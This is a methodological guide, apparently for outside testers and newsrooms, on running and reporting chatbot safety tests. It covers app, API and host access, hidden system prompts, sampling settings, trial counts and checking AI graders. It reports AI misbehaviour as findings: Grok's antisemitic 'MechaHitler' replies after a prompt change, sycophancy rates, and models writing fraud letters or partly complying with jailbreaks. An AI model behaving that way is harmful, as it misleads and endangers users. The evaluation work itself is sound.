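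Wang and colleagues divide this path into nine layers, from the text box to the display of the answer. They could control some layers, for example by turning off memory and opening a fresh conversation for every prompt. But they couldn't turn off web search in Gemini, so they asked the model not to use it, and they couldn't confirm which model weights had produced an answer in any of the apps. A volunteer with a phone should use the app as a typical customer would, which mostly means leaving the default settings alone, and then list those settings.

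Much less is added to the volunteer's request when it goes through the API. The tester controls the system prompt and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. The model has only the tools the tester provides, and it sees earlier conversations only if the tester sends them again. The developer may still apply filters and watch accounts for misuse. An API test is easier to describe than an app test because the tester made most of the choices, but the tester still can't see some of the system.

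The third route is through a host, a company that runs a model someone else developed. Microsoft's Azure, for example, offers OpenAI's models, and many companies host open-weight ones. To save money, a host may quantize a model, storing its numbers less precisely. It may also shorten the context length, the amount of text the model can process at once. In a long conversation, the model could then lose the opening messages, including any in which the user mentioned being 14. A host can also add or remove filters.

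The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns of faults that are easy to overlook, such as bugs in the software that runs the model. It suggests first running a few test questions and comparing the scores with those the developer or others have published. This would catch a badly broken model, but it might miss one that still answers science questions well and has become less likely to refuse. The report of a safety test on a hosted model should therefore name the host and limit its conclusions to that host.

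Some companies only pass requests on to the companies that run the models. Kirgis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through one of these intermediaries, OpenRouter, and said so in their paper. If they had reported only that they used "the API", readers would not have known that an intermediary was involved.

### Who can see the system prompt

Only some developers publish the system prompts of their apps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI did, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so either he did not count xAI or its practice had changed. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps, but not its API. They omit the descriptions of the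 tools Claude can use, which may affect its answers.

API testers know what they sent, but the developer may have added to it. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without supplying it, and got the right answer. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Users on OpenAI's forum have complained, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, that they can't remove or change the date. xAI has published a similar text that it puts before requests to Grok through its API. Most API testers therefore can't establish that there was no system prompt, so "we sent no system prompt" is more accurate than "no system prompt".

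| Access surface | Who writes the system prompt | What the tester can see | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer | Nothing, or a published version that may be incomplete | That the default prompt was in place and hidden, with a dated copy of any published version |
| Developer's API | The tester, possibly with additions by the developer | The tester's own text | The full text sent, or that the tester sent none |
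| Third-party host | The tester, possibly with additions by the host or developer | The tester's own text | The same as for the API, plus the name of the host |
| Another company's product built on the model | That company | Usually nothing | The product and company, and that the prompt was hidden |

Testers sometimes ask a chatbot to reveal its system prompt. The chatbot generates its reply as it would any other answer, so the reply may be incomplete or invented. A report shouldn't present it as the actual system prompt.

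### Grok in July 2025

The system prompt matters because a few sentences in it can change how a chatbot behaves for all its users. In July 2025 the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained the incident in a statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

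According to the statement, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI then ran experiments to find which of them had caused the offensive replies, and identified three passages. These were instructions to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values in some cases, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

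In London those 16 hours ran from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. on 8 July, while in California they began on the evening of the 7th. A test dated "7 July" with no time zone could have been run before or after the change.

xAI had also changed Grok's instructions a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend it added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It is not among the three passages that xAI later blamed. Two changes therefore overlapped, and only xAI could run the experiments needed to separate their effects. The case is strong evidence that new instructions can transform a chatbot overnight, and weaker evidence about which instructions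 did it.

It also shows that a published prompt can differ from the one in use. Willison looked for the line about telling it like it is in the history of xAI's published prompts and didn't find it. A tester who had carefully copied the public version that day would have reported an incomplete prompt. A few days later, xAI kept the name Grok 4 but edited the prompts again, partly because the model had been searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own (Willison, 2025).

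### What carries over from one surface to another

Studies that compare apps with APIs don't support the common assumption that the app is generally safer because the developer has added protections to it. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to apps and APIs between March and May 2026. On average the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, in which the model reads someone's account of a dispute and then a version with the roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times in 56% of cases in the app and 27% through the API.

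Kirgis and colleagues found that two OpenAI models behaved differently through the API and in the ChatGPT app. They ran 14 scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both surfaces, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API. OpenAI offers the API model names used in the study so that researchers can evaluate the models in ChatGPT, but the API results did not match the app results for either model.

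A third comparison, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), gave psychological questionnaires to seven models. The models appeared less hostile through the API than in the app, though the researchers would have expected the app to be more restricted.

None of these studies counted how often a model helps with fraud or violence, where an app's filters may matter more. But a tester can't assume that a result from one type of access is too high or too low for the other.

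Copying the app's system prompt into the API isn't enough to make its scores match the app's. Wang and colleagues tried this with system prompts that were circulating publicly. The API's answers became about as inconsistent from one run to the next as the app's, but the average absolute gap between their scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings didn't close the gap either. The prompts may have been out of date, and more accurate copies might help more, but outside testers rarely have them.

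Rankings carry over from the API to the apps better than rates do, provided the differences between systems are large. Across the nine tests, the correlation between the seven systems' rankings through the API and in the apps averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.96 on a test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on one where every system scored between 92% and 96%. An API ranking based on close scores is therefore a poor guide to the ranking in the apps. Kirgis and colleagues also found GPT-4o worse than GPT-5 on both surfaces, but by different margins. It showed about three times as much harmful behaviour in the app and, by their figures, roughly six times as much or more through the API.

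An existence claim, which says only that a system can produce a given output, is easier to limit to what the test showed. If the app writes the letter to the pensioner, customers of that app could get it, whatever the API would have done. If the API writes it, the model can and will do so under those conditions, though a filter in the app might have stopped it. Refusals generalize least from one type of access to another, because the app may refuse due to a filter that the API doesn't have.

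Developers whose models fail an API test often object that the tester missed the app's safeguards, as OpenAI did over the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of GPT-5. The objection is sound when the headline names the app. OpenAI makes a similar argument for running a baseline in Codex, saying that tests should include the interface users are likely to rely on. But a developer who objects should also show that the app does better on the same prompts, because the research gives no reason to assume it does.

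Many products are built on the API, and their users get none of ChatGPT's extra protections. A homework helper or companion app may use the same model with only the instructions and filters its maker added. This is a good reason to run API tests and publish the results, but those results don't support a headline about ChatGPT. A test without a system prompt also doesn't describe the homework helper exactly, because its maker will have written one. Testers who want to make claims about such products should test a few of them, or at least run the API with a realistic system prompt and publish that prompt.

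App tests are hard to run because they take a lot of labour. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste every message by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the work, but warn that the terms of service may restrict automation, even for research. A tester with little time could run the full set of prompts through the API and a random sample of them through the app, and report the two sets of results separately.

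### Two model entries

ISED wants enough detail for others to repeat a test or work out how it relates to their own use of the model. For the charity's test of an invented product, ExampleChat, the entry could read:

- Product: ExampleChat for Android, app version 5.2, free plan, used in the United Kingdom.
- Model: the app displayed "Example 3" and offered no choice of model. It gave no version number, and we don't know whether it used more than one model.
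- Account: new, with a stated age of 34. Memory off, no custom instructions, a fresh conversation for each prompt.
- Tools: web search on, as it is by default. The app showed that it had searched for 6 of the 100 answers.
- System prompt and filters: the developer's defaults, which we could not see. The developer does not publish its system prompt.
- Time: 12 October 2026, 10:05 to 16:40 British Summer Time (UTC+1). We repeated five prompts at the end and saw no clear change.
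- Records: the full text and a screenshot of every conversation, with its start time. We also saved the developer's release notes that day.

If the charity had used the API instead, it could write:

- Model: we requested example-3-2026-09-15, a dated snapshot. Every response gave the same name.
- Route: the developer's own API, with no other company in between, from an account registered in the United Kingdom.
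- System prompt: we sent none. The developer may have added its own.
- Tools and memory: none. We sent each prompt as a separate request.
- Filters: the API's defaults. We added none.
- Time: 13 October 2026, 08:00 to 08:50 UTC.
- Records: every request and response in full, with the time, the settings and any identifying codes that the API returned.
- Scope: these results describe the API. We did not test the ExampleChat app.

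## Sampling settings and number of samples

Two people who reach the same snapshot by the same route can still get different answers by chance, such as a refusal for one and a usable scam letter for the other. A report must therefore state the settings that control this variation, if the tester knows them, and the number of answers used to calculate each figure.

### How a model picks each word

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model writes one token at a time. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, so a token with a probability of 12% comes up about 12 times in 100. The model then scores the vocabulary again with that token added to the text, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

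Temperature changes the probabilities. Suppose the charity asks for a letter that would persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings, and only two first words have any real chance. "Sorry" would begin a refusal and "Dear" would begin the letter. "Sorry" scores 2 points higher. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, before it converts them, which gives:

P("Dear") = 1 / (1 + e^(2/T))

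At a temperature of 1, the model begins the letter 12% of the time. The rate falls to 2% at 0.5 and rises to 27% at 2. Real refusals rarely depend on one word, but the example shows how temperature can change a harmful-response rate while the model and the prompt stay the same.

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. With a top-p of 0.8, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 80%. "Sorry" alone has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1, so "Dear" would never be drawn. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its APIs, recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both. A low value of either can hide a failure that customers would see at the default settings.

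Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports them all. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that higher effort generally improves performance. The effect of higher effort on safety test results is harder to predict. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to notice that a request is harmful, but if it complies anyway, its answer may be more useful to the person asking.

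### When the settings are fixed or hidden

Testers can no longer set the temperature on many new models. Customers have to leave out temperature and top-p when they use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026 according to its *Release notes* (2026). Moonshot AI doesn't let customers change either setting on Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept these settings, according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. A report on one of these models can list these settings as "fixed by the developer".

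Reasoning effort has become the more important setting to report, and reporting it only as "default" is not enough. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the default is high for Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so testing both at their defaults would compare different levels of effort. Matching the labels doesn't fully solve this, because the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 says the company changed the number of tokens behind each level after Opus 4.7.

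People who test a model through an app usually can't see its sampling settings. They can report which mode they chose, whether the app showed any reasoning before its answer, and that the other settings were hidden defaults. They shouldn't guess the temperature. They can measure the variation directly by sending some of the prompts several times and reporting how often the verdict changed, which is more useful to most readers than the temperature.

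### Variation at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as true "at least theoretically", but in practice the answers often differ.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. The blogger msuiche gives an extreme example in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding the 0.1, it returns 0.1.

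Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this explanation for why identical requests can get different answers. Willison quotes the company as saying that batch sizes vary because server load varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting numerical differences are tiny but can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly level. According to msuiche, the company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens.

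Factors other than batching can also change results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines what happens when requests are sent one at a time and the server reuses stored work from an earlier request. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain to refuse will probably keep refusing, but one that is about equally likely to refuse or comply may not. OpenAI has deprecated its API's "seed", a number meant to make the random draws repeatable, and never guaranteed that it would produce identical answers.

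Testing at temperature zero is therefore no substitute for repeated trials. The results may also describe conditions that customers never encounter. In the scam letter example, a test at temperature zero would find only refusals, while customers at a temperature of 1 would get the letter 12% of the time.

### The counts a report needs

A report that gives a rate should state:

- the number of distinct prompts
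- the number of trials per prompt
- the number of turns in each conversation
- any retries, and the reason for them
- any runs the tester discarded, and why
- the stopping rule, meaning how the tester decided when to stop
- how the tester combined several trials of one prompt

The number of turns matters because a longer conversation has more chances to produce a harmful answer. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, a 20-turn conversation would have a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Testers also need to distinguish turns from trials. The conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, for example, contained 1,120 turns but counted as only 56 trials.

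Retries can substantially raise the measured rate of harmful answers. If a prompt has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tester presses "regenerate" once whenever the first answer is harmless, the chance of getting a harmful answer rises to 51%. Resending a prompt after a network error doesn't raise the rate this way, so the reason for a retry matters. Some retries are automatic. Anthropic lets API customers pass requests that Fable 5.2 declines to an older model, so a tester who had switched this on would be counting answers from two models.

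Discarding runs changes the total used to calculate a rate. Fable 5.2's reasoning counts towards the response length limit, so if the limit is low, the reasoning can use it up before the model writes any answer. If 20 of 100 responses were blank and 24 were harmful, the harmful rate would be 24% with the blanks and 30% without them. Either rate may be defensible, but readers need the total number of responses both with and without the blanks.

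The stopping rule is easy to forget, but it can bias the reported failure rate. If many testers each stopped at their first harmful answer and reported one failure out of the trials they had run, their reported rates would average about 8% when the true rate was 2%.

How a tester combines trials can affect the result more than anything else on the list. For example, a tester might run each prompt ten times on a model that gives a harmful answer in 20% of trials on every prompt. If one harmful answer is enough to fail a prompt, about 89% of prompts fail. If failure takes a majority, fewer than 1% do. The mean across all trials is 20%. Counting any failure is suitable for testing what happens when a determined user keeps asking, while the mean is suitable for a customer who asks once. A majority rule is hard to justify for serious harms, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer four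 times in ten would still pass.

No standard number of trials exists. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents say they run each task five times and warn that a single run can significantly overstate or understate performance. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a study of low-budget evaluation, uses data with 80 trials per task and treats even the result from all 80 as an estimate.

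### What a result of zero shows

A small test can easily miss a real problem. If a model fails in 2% of trials, and the trials are independent (the result of one doesn't help to predict another), the chance that 50 trials include no failures is 0.98^50, or about 36%. It takes 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A test that found no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call the one-sided 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

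| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 14% | 33% |
| 50 | 6% | 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8% |

When a test finds no failures in more than about 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A newsroom that tried five prompts and got five refusals can report that, but its result is compatible with a model that fails almost half the time.

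### Why ten trials of one prompt are not ten prompts

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials of one prompt usually aren't independent. If a model writes the scam letter once, it is more likely to write it again than to help with some other fraud. The Princeton researchers describe two systems with the same overall score. One fails on the same tasks every time, and the other fails on different tasks in each run. Repeating the tasks would add little information about the first system and much more about the second.

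Survey statisticians have a formula for this. With n prompts, m trials of each, and a correlation of ρ between trials of the same prompt, the test is worth about

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. A correlation of 0 means that every prompt has the same chance of failing, and 1 means that each prompt either always fails or never does. With 20 prompts, ten trials each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 trials count as about 36. Further repetition barely helps, since even a million trials of each prompt would count as no more than 40. The tester would learn far more about fraud requests in general from 200 different prompts tried once.

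A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every trial had the same result. The cautious choice is then to count prompts instead of trials. If 200 trials spread across 20 prompts produce no failures, counting prompts gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, whereas treating the trials as independent gives 1.5%.

Testers who have access to a statistician can account for the correlation more precisely. For instance, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* ran prompts several times and used a statistical model that gives each prompt its own baseline.

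### These prompts or prompts like them

How much the correlation matters depends on what the rate is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report that NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included. Similarly, the charity might want to know the harmful-response rate for its own prompts or for requests for help with fraud in general.

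Suppose 60 of the 200 trials above were harmful, a rate of 30%. The 95% interval for the rate on the same 20 prompts is about 26% to 34%, because the only uncertainty is how the model would answer them next time. The interval for similar prompts is wider, about 18% to 46%, because another 20 prompts might have been easier or harder. Treating all 200 trials as independent would give 24% to 37%, which is too wide for the same prompts and too narrow for similar ones.

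Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the exact questions tested but not on similar questions. The summary also compares two sets of puzzles, logic problems and word problems about tables, on which the models averaged roughly 83%. Results on the logic problems were less consistent for each question but varied less from one question to the next, so repeated trials would have been more useful for that set.

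Most headlines about outside tests make the broader claim, so they need the wider interval. ISED also defines its intervals this way. It doesn't name a formula, but its range of 74% to 89% for 83 correct answers out of 100 matches the Wilson method, a standard one for percentages. Even the wider interval assumes the prompts resemble a random draw from the requests the tester has in mind. If the charity's staff wrote prompts that no fraudster would send, writing more of them wouldn't help.

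### Choosing prompts after seeing the answers

Suppose the charity had tried 300 prompts, each with a 10% chance of a harmful answer, and got 30 harmful answers, and that staff had then dropped 200 of the prompts that produced harmless answers because they seemed uninteresting, and published the other 100. The headline would again be "harmful help in 30% of tests", and every answer would be genuine. But anyone who sent those 100 prompts again would get harmful answers about 10% of the time.

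Testers can exaggerate a failure rate without intending to, for example by cutting a prompt because it "didn't work" or rewriting it until it does. Choosing which products to report can have the same effect. If a campaign group put 100 prompts to each of five chatbots that all had a true failure rate of 20%, the highest of the five results would average about 25%. A report on only the worst-scoring chatbot would exaggerate the problem, and which chatbot it named would depend partly on chance.

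A record of all attempts lets a reader see, for example, that 30 harmful answers came from 300 prompts, and recalculate the rate. The International Network asks testers to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to label each log as a trial run or part of the final test. If the log has to stay private, the tester can still publish the totals.

A tester who kept rewriting prompts until they worked can't calculate a fair rate from the log. Unless the tester set some prompts aside beforehand, as the Network advises, a rate calculated from new answers applies only to users who have found wording that works. The report should state this limit.

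Testers can also preregister a test, which means settling its aims and method before collecting data. The Network considers this best practice. A newsroom could do a simple version by emailing its prompts, number of trials and grading rule to someone outside the project before the first test.

### The minimum for each kind of claim

One complete saved transcript, with the details that identify the system, can prove that a failure occurred. The proof doesn't depend on the settings or the number of attempts, but both are worth reporting because readers will want to know whether the tester asked twice or 2,000 times. The tester can select the worst answer for this purpose, provided the report doesn't call it typical.

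A report that gives a rate must also give the sampling settings, all the counts listed above and an uncertainty interval. It must state whether the interval applies only to the prompts tested or also to similar ones.

A report comparing two systems needs to give all of this for both, along with a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. ISED points out that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may reflect no real difference. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the model that scored 87 could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better than the other.

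When a test gives two systems the same prompts, the tester should also publish the result for each prompt. Suppose one chatbot fails on 30 of 100 prompts and another on 20. If the first chatbot also fails on all 20 of those prompts, the two differ on only ten prompts, and the second does better on all ten. If the chatbots were equally safe, one of them would do better on all ten by chance only about once in 500 tests. If the failures mostly fall on different prompts, the same totals are much weaker evidence that the second chatbot is safer.

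For the charity's test of ExampleChat, the entry could read:

- Settings: the app's default mode. The app did not show a temperature, top-p or reasoning effort.
- Prompts: 100, all written before the test. We used every one and changed none.
- Trials: one per prompt, each with a single message and a single answer.
- Retries: two, both after the app showed a connection error.
- Discarded runs: none. We repeated five prompts at the end to check for changes, and left those five answers out of the rate.
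- Stopping rule: we stopped when we had an answer to every prompt.
- Result: 30 of 100 answers harmful. The 95% interval for similar prompts is 22% to 40% (Wilson method), before allowing for grading mistakes.

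## Checking the grader against human judgment

The charity's figure of 30 harmful answers in 100 came from an AI grader, so its accuracy depends on the grader's. A larger test would not help, because a grader that wrongly flags one in five harmless answers will do the same in a test of 10,000 answers, and the larger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The only remedy is to have people grade some of the same answers and count how often the grader disagrees with them.

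### Kinds of grader and their usual mistakes

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, a program that looks for set phrases. It might count every answer without "I can't help with that" as harmful. Anyone can rerun the rule and get the same result, but it ignores meaning. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that harm rates from such a rule matched human judgments poorly. The phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A rule that looks for refusals would also pass a recurring failure described in *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of risks to children, in which the model declines a request and then offers information that serves the same purpose.

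An AI grader judges each answer using a rubric, a set of written instructions. It can handle paraphrase and grade thousands of answers in an hour. Its typical mistake is reacting to an answer's topic or tone instead of its content. It can also misread refusals, which ISED gives as an example of a systematic error that human spot checks can catch. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the AI grader labelled many refusals as compliance but rarely labelled compliance as refusal.

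Lay readers can say whether an answer would alarm an ordinary person, but they usually can't tell whether a confident technical explanation is right. They also disagree with each other. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent regrade answers to 30 prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time.

Subject experts can check the facts, though they cost more and don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health. Their reliability scores ran from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes the disagreement to principled differences over what makes a good answer, which more training would not remove. Narrower questions may still help. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) assessed answers on five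 things a reader can observe, such as whether the answer names the danger and whether it gives a specific helpline. Agreement on these ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, but agreeing that an answer lists a helpline doesn't mean psychiatrists will agree on whether the answer is good.

### Three questions inside one label

The word "harmful" can cover at least three questions:

- Did the model refuse?
- Is the answer accurate?
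- Does it add anything to what a search would give?

Suppose the charity asks for help with a fraud and the chatbot explains a scheme that any bank's security system would stop. The chatbot has not refused, so its safeguards failed, but the answer would be of little use to a fraudster. If the scheme would work but the bank already describes it on its page of scam warnings, the answer is accurate but adds almost nothing.

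Studies differ in which of these questions they address. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts an answer as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if the instructions would fail in practice. That definition suits a study of whether safeguards hold, but it would not support a headline saying that a chatbot enables crime. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats whether a model helps someone do more than they could with an internet search as a matter for separate studies with human participants.

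Few outside testers can run such a study, but they can treat the questions separately. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives its human graders four labels: refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent. As a rough check, a small team could also spend ten minutes per harmful answer looking for the same information online, and report the result as a separate count.

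A refusal can be unsafe. If a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager only that it can't discuss the subject, most clinicians would call that a failure. Tests of how a model treats vulnerable users therefore need a rubric that specifies what a good answer contains.

### How to validate a grader

Several of the checklists ask for validation but say little about how to do it. The procedure has six steps.

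1. Fix the rubric before anyone grades. If it changes later, say so. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* discloses that it added a line to its rubric after the first round of human grading.
2. Draw a sample that includes answers the grader flagged and answers it passed. A sample of flagged answers can reveal false alarms, but it can't reveal harm that the grader missed.
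3. Have at least two people grade the sample separately. They should not see the grader's verdict or, if possible, the name of the model.
4. Measure how often these people agree, before they discuss anything.
5. Settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third person.
6. Compare the grader with the settled labels, and publish the counts.

The order of the last three steps matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has one of the more careful validations in an outside test. Its human labels cover 600 answers, and for two of the four models the sample balanced answers the automated graders had counted as successful attacks with answers they had not. Overall, the automated set-up agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of answers. But the team rechecked only the answers on which people and the automated set-up had disagreed. Relabelling these blind helps, but rechecking only disagreements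 can raise the agreement figure and never lower it, and it leaves uncorrected any answer that both got wrong.

Results from balanced samples also need an adjustment. For example, a grader might flag 120 of 1,000 answers. The team checks 100 flagged answers and finds 67 harmful, then checks 100 unflagged answers and finds one harmful. Among the checked answers that people call harmless, the grader passed 75%. But unflagged answers far outnumber flagged ones in the whole test, so weighting each group by its real size raises the figure to about 96%. A report should therefore say how the team drew the sample and whether its error rates describe the sample or the whole test.

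### Reading the four counts

Suppose people check a random sample of 200 answers, with this result:

| | Humans say harmful | Humans say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader says harmful | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Grader says harmless | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes, 171 of 180, or 95%. Raw agreement is the share of all answers that the grader and the humans labeled the same way, 189 of 200, or 94.5%.

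Raw agreement sounds impressive, but a grader that called everything harmless would score 90% on this sample. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both sides had handed out their labels at random, in the same proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Humans label 10% of the answers harmful, and the grader labels 13.5% harmful. By chance, they would both label 1.35% of the answers harmful and 77.85% harmless, agreeing on 79.2%. They actually agree on 94.5%, so kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.74, compared with zero for the grader that labels everything harmless.

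Even this fairly good grader is wrong about 9 of the 27 answers it flags, or one in three. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms.

The charity said that its staff agreed with the grader on 44 of 50 answers. That figure doesn't show whether the grader flagged too many answers or too few. Suppose the 50 were a random sample and the grader had flagged 15. If all six disagreements were false alarms, 9 of the 50 answers were harmful, a rate of 18%. If all six were harmful answers that the grader had missed, the rate was 42%. The charity could have resolved this in one more line by reporting the number of answers flagged by both the grader and the staff, by the grader only, by the staff only, and by neither.

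### Correcting the rate

When a tester knows the grader's error rates, a formula can remove their average effect. The observed rate has two parts, the harmful answers that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

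*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the grader in the table, an observed 12% becomes 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8%, and an observed 6% becomes 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1%. If these figures came from two chatbots, one would look twice as bad as the other before correction and about seven times as bad after it.

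The 1% estimate is fragile because it comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. When the observed rate is close to the grader's false-alarm rate, a small error in either can multiply the estimate or erase it. An observed rate of 4%, for example, would give an estimated true rate below zero. In that case, evaluators should report that the test could not distinguish the true rate from zero.

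The error rates are also estimates. With 171 of 180 harmless answers passed, the 95% interval for specificity is roughly 91% to 97%. This alone means that the true rate behind the observed 12% could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. The interval for sensitivity is even wider because it depends on only 20 harmful answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty.

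A weaker grader magnifies errors in the observed rate more, because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This divisor is 0.85 in the example, but it would be 0.2 for a grader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would then become an error of five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) suggests checking and reporting the divisor before trusting any correction.

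Fiedler worries most about testers who measure a grader's error rates on one model and use them to correct the results for another. A grader's error rates can differ between two equally safe systems, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed, and applying the same correction to both does not remove the false difference. If two chatbots both give harmful answers 10% of the time, a grader with 90% sensitivity on both, but 95% specificity on one and 90% on the other, will flag 13.5% and 18% of their answers as harmful. Correcting both with the 95% figure gives 10% and 15%. In Fiedler's own data, on biology exam questions, one grader was barely better than chance on one model's answers and moderately good on another's. In one comparison, using shared error rates identified the wrong model as better with high confidence. A ranking of models therefore needs a separate human check of the grader on each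 model.

Repeated trials also increase the effect of a grader's false alarms. Suppose a tester runs each prompt ten times and counts it as failed if any answer is flagged. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will then fail about 40% of prompts even if every answer is harmless, assuming its mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in practice. In one comparison, an attack method that relies on very many attempts had the highest apparent success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

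### How accurate AI graders are

Published accuracy figures range from chance level to about 95%. Most of that variation probably comes from which answers the researchers chose to grade.

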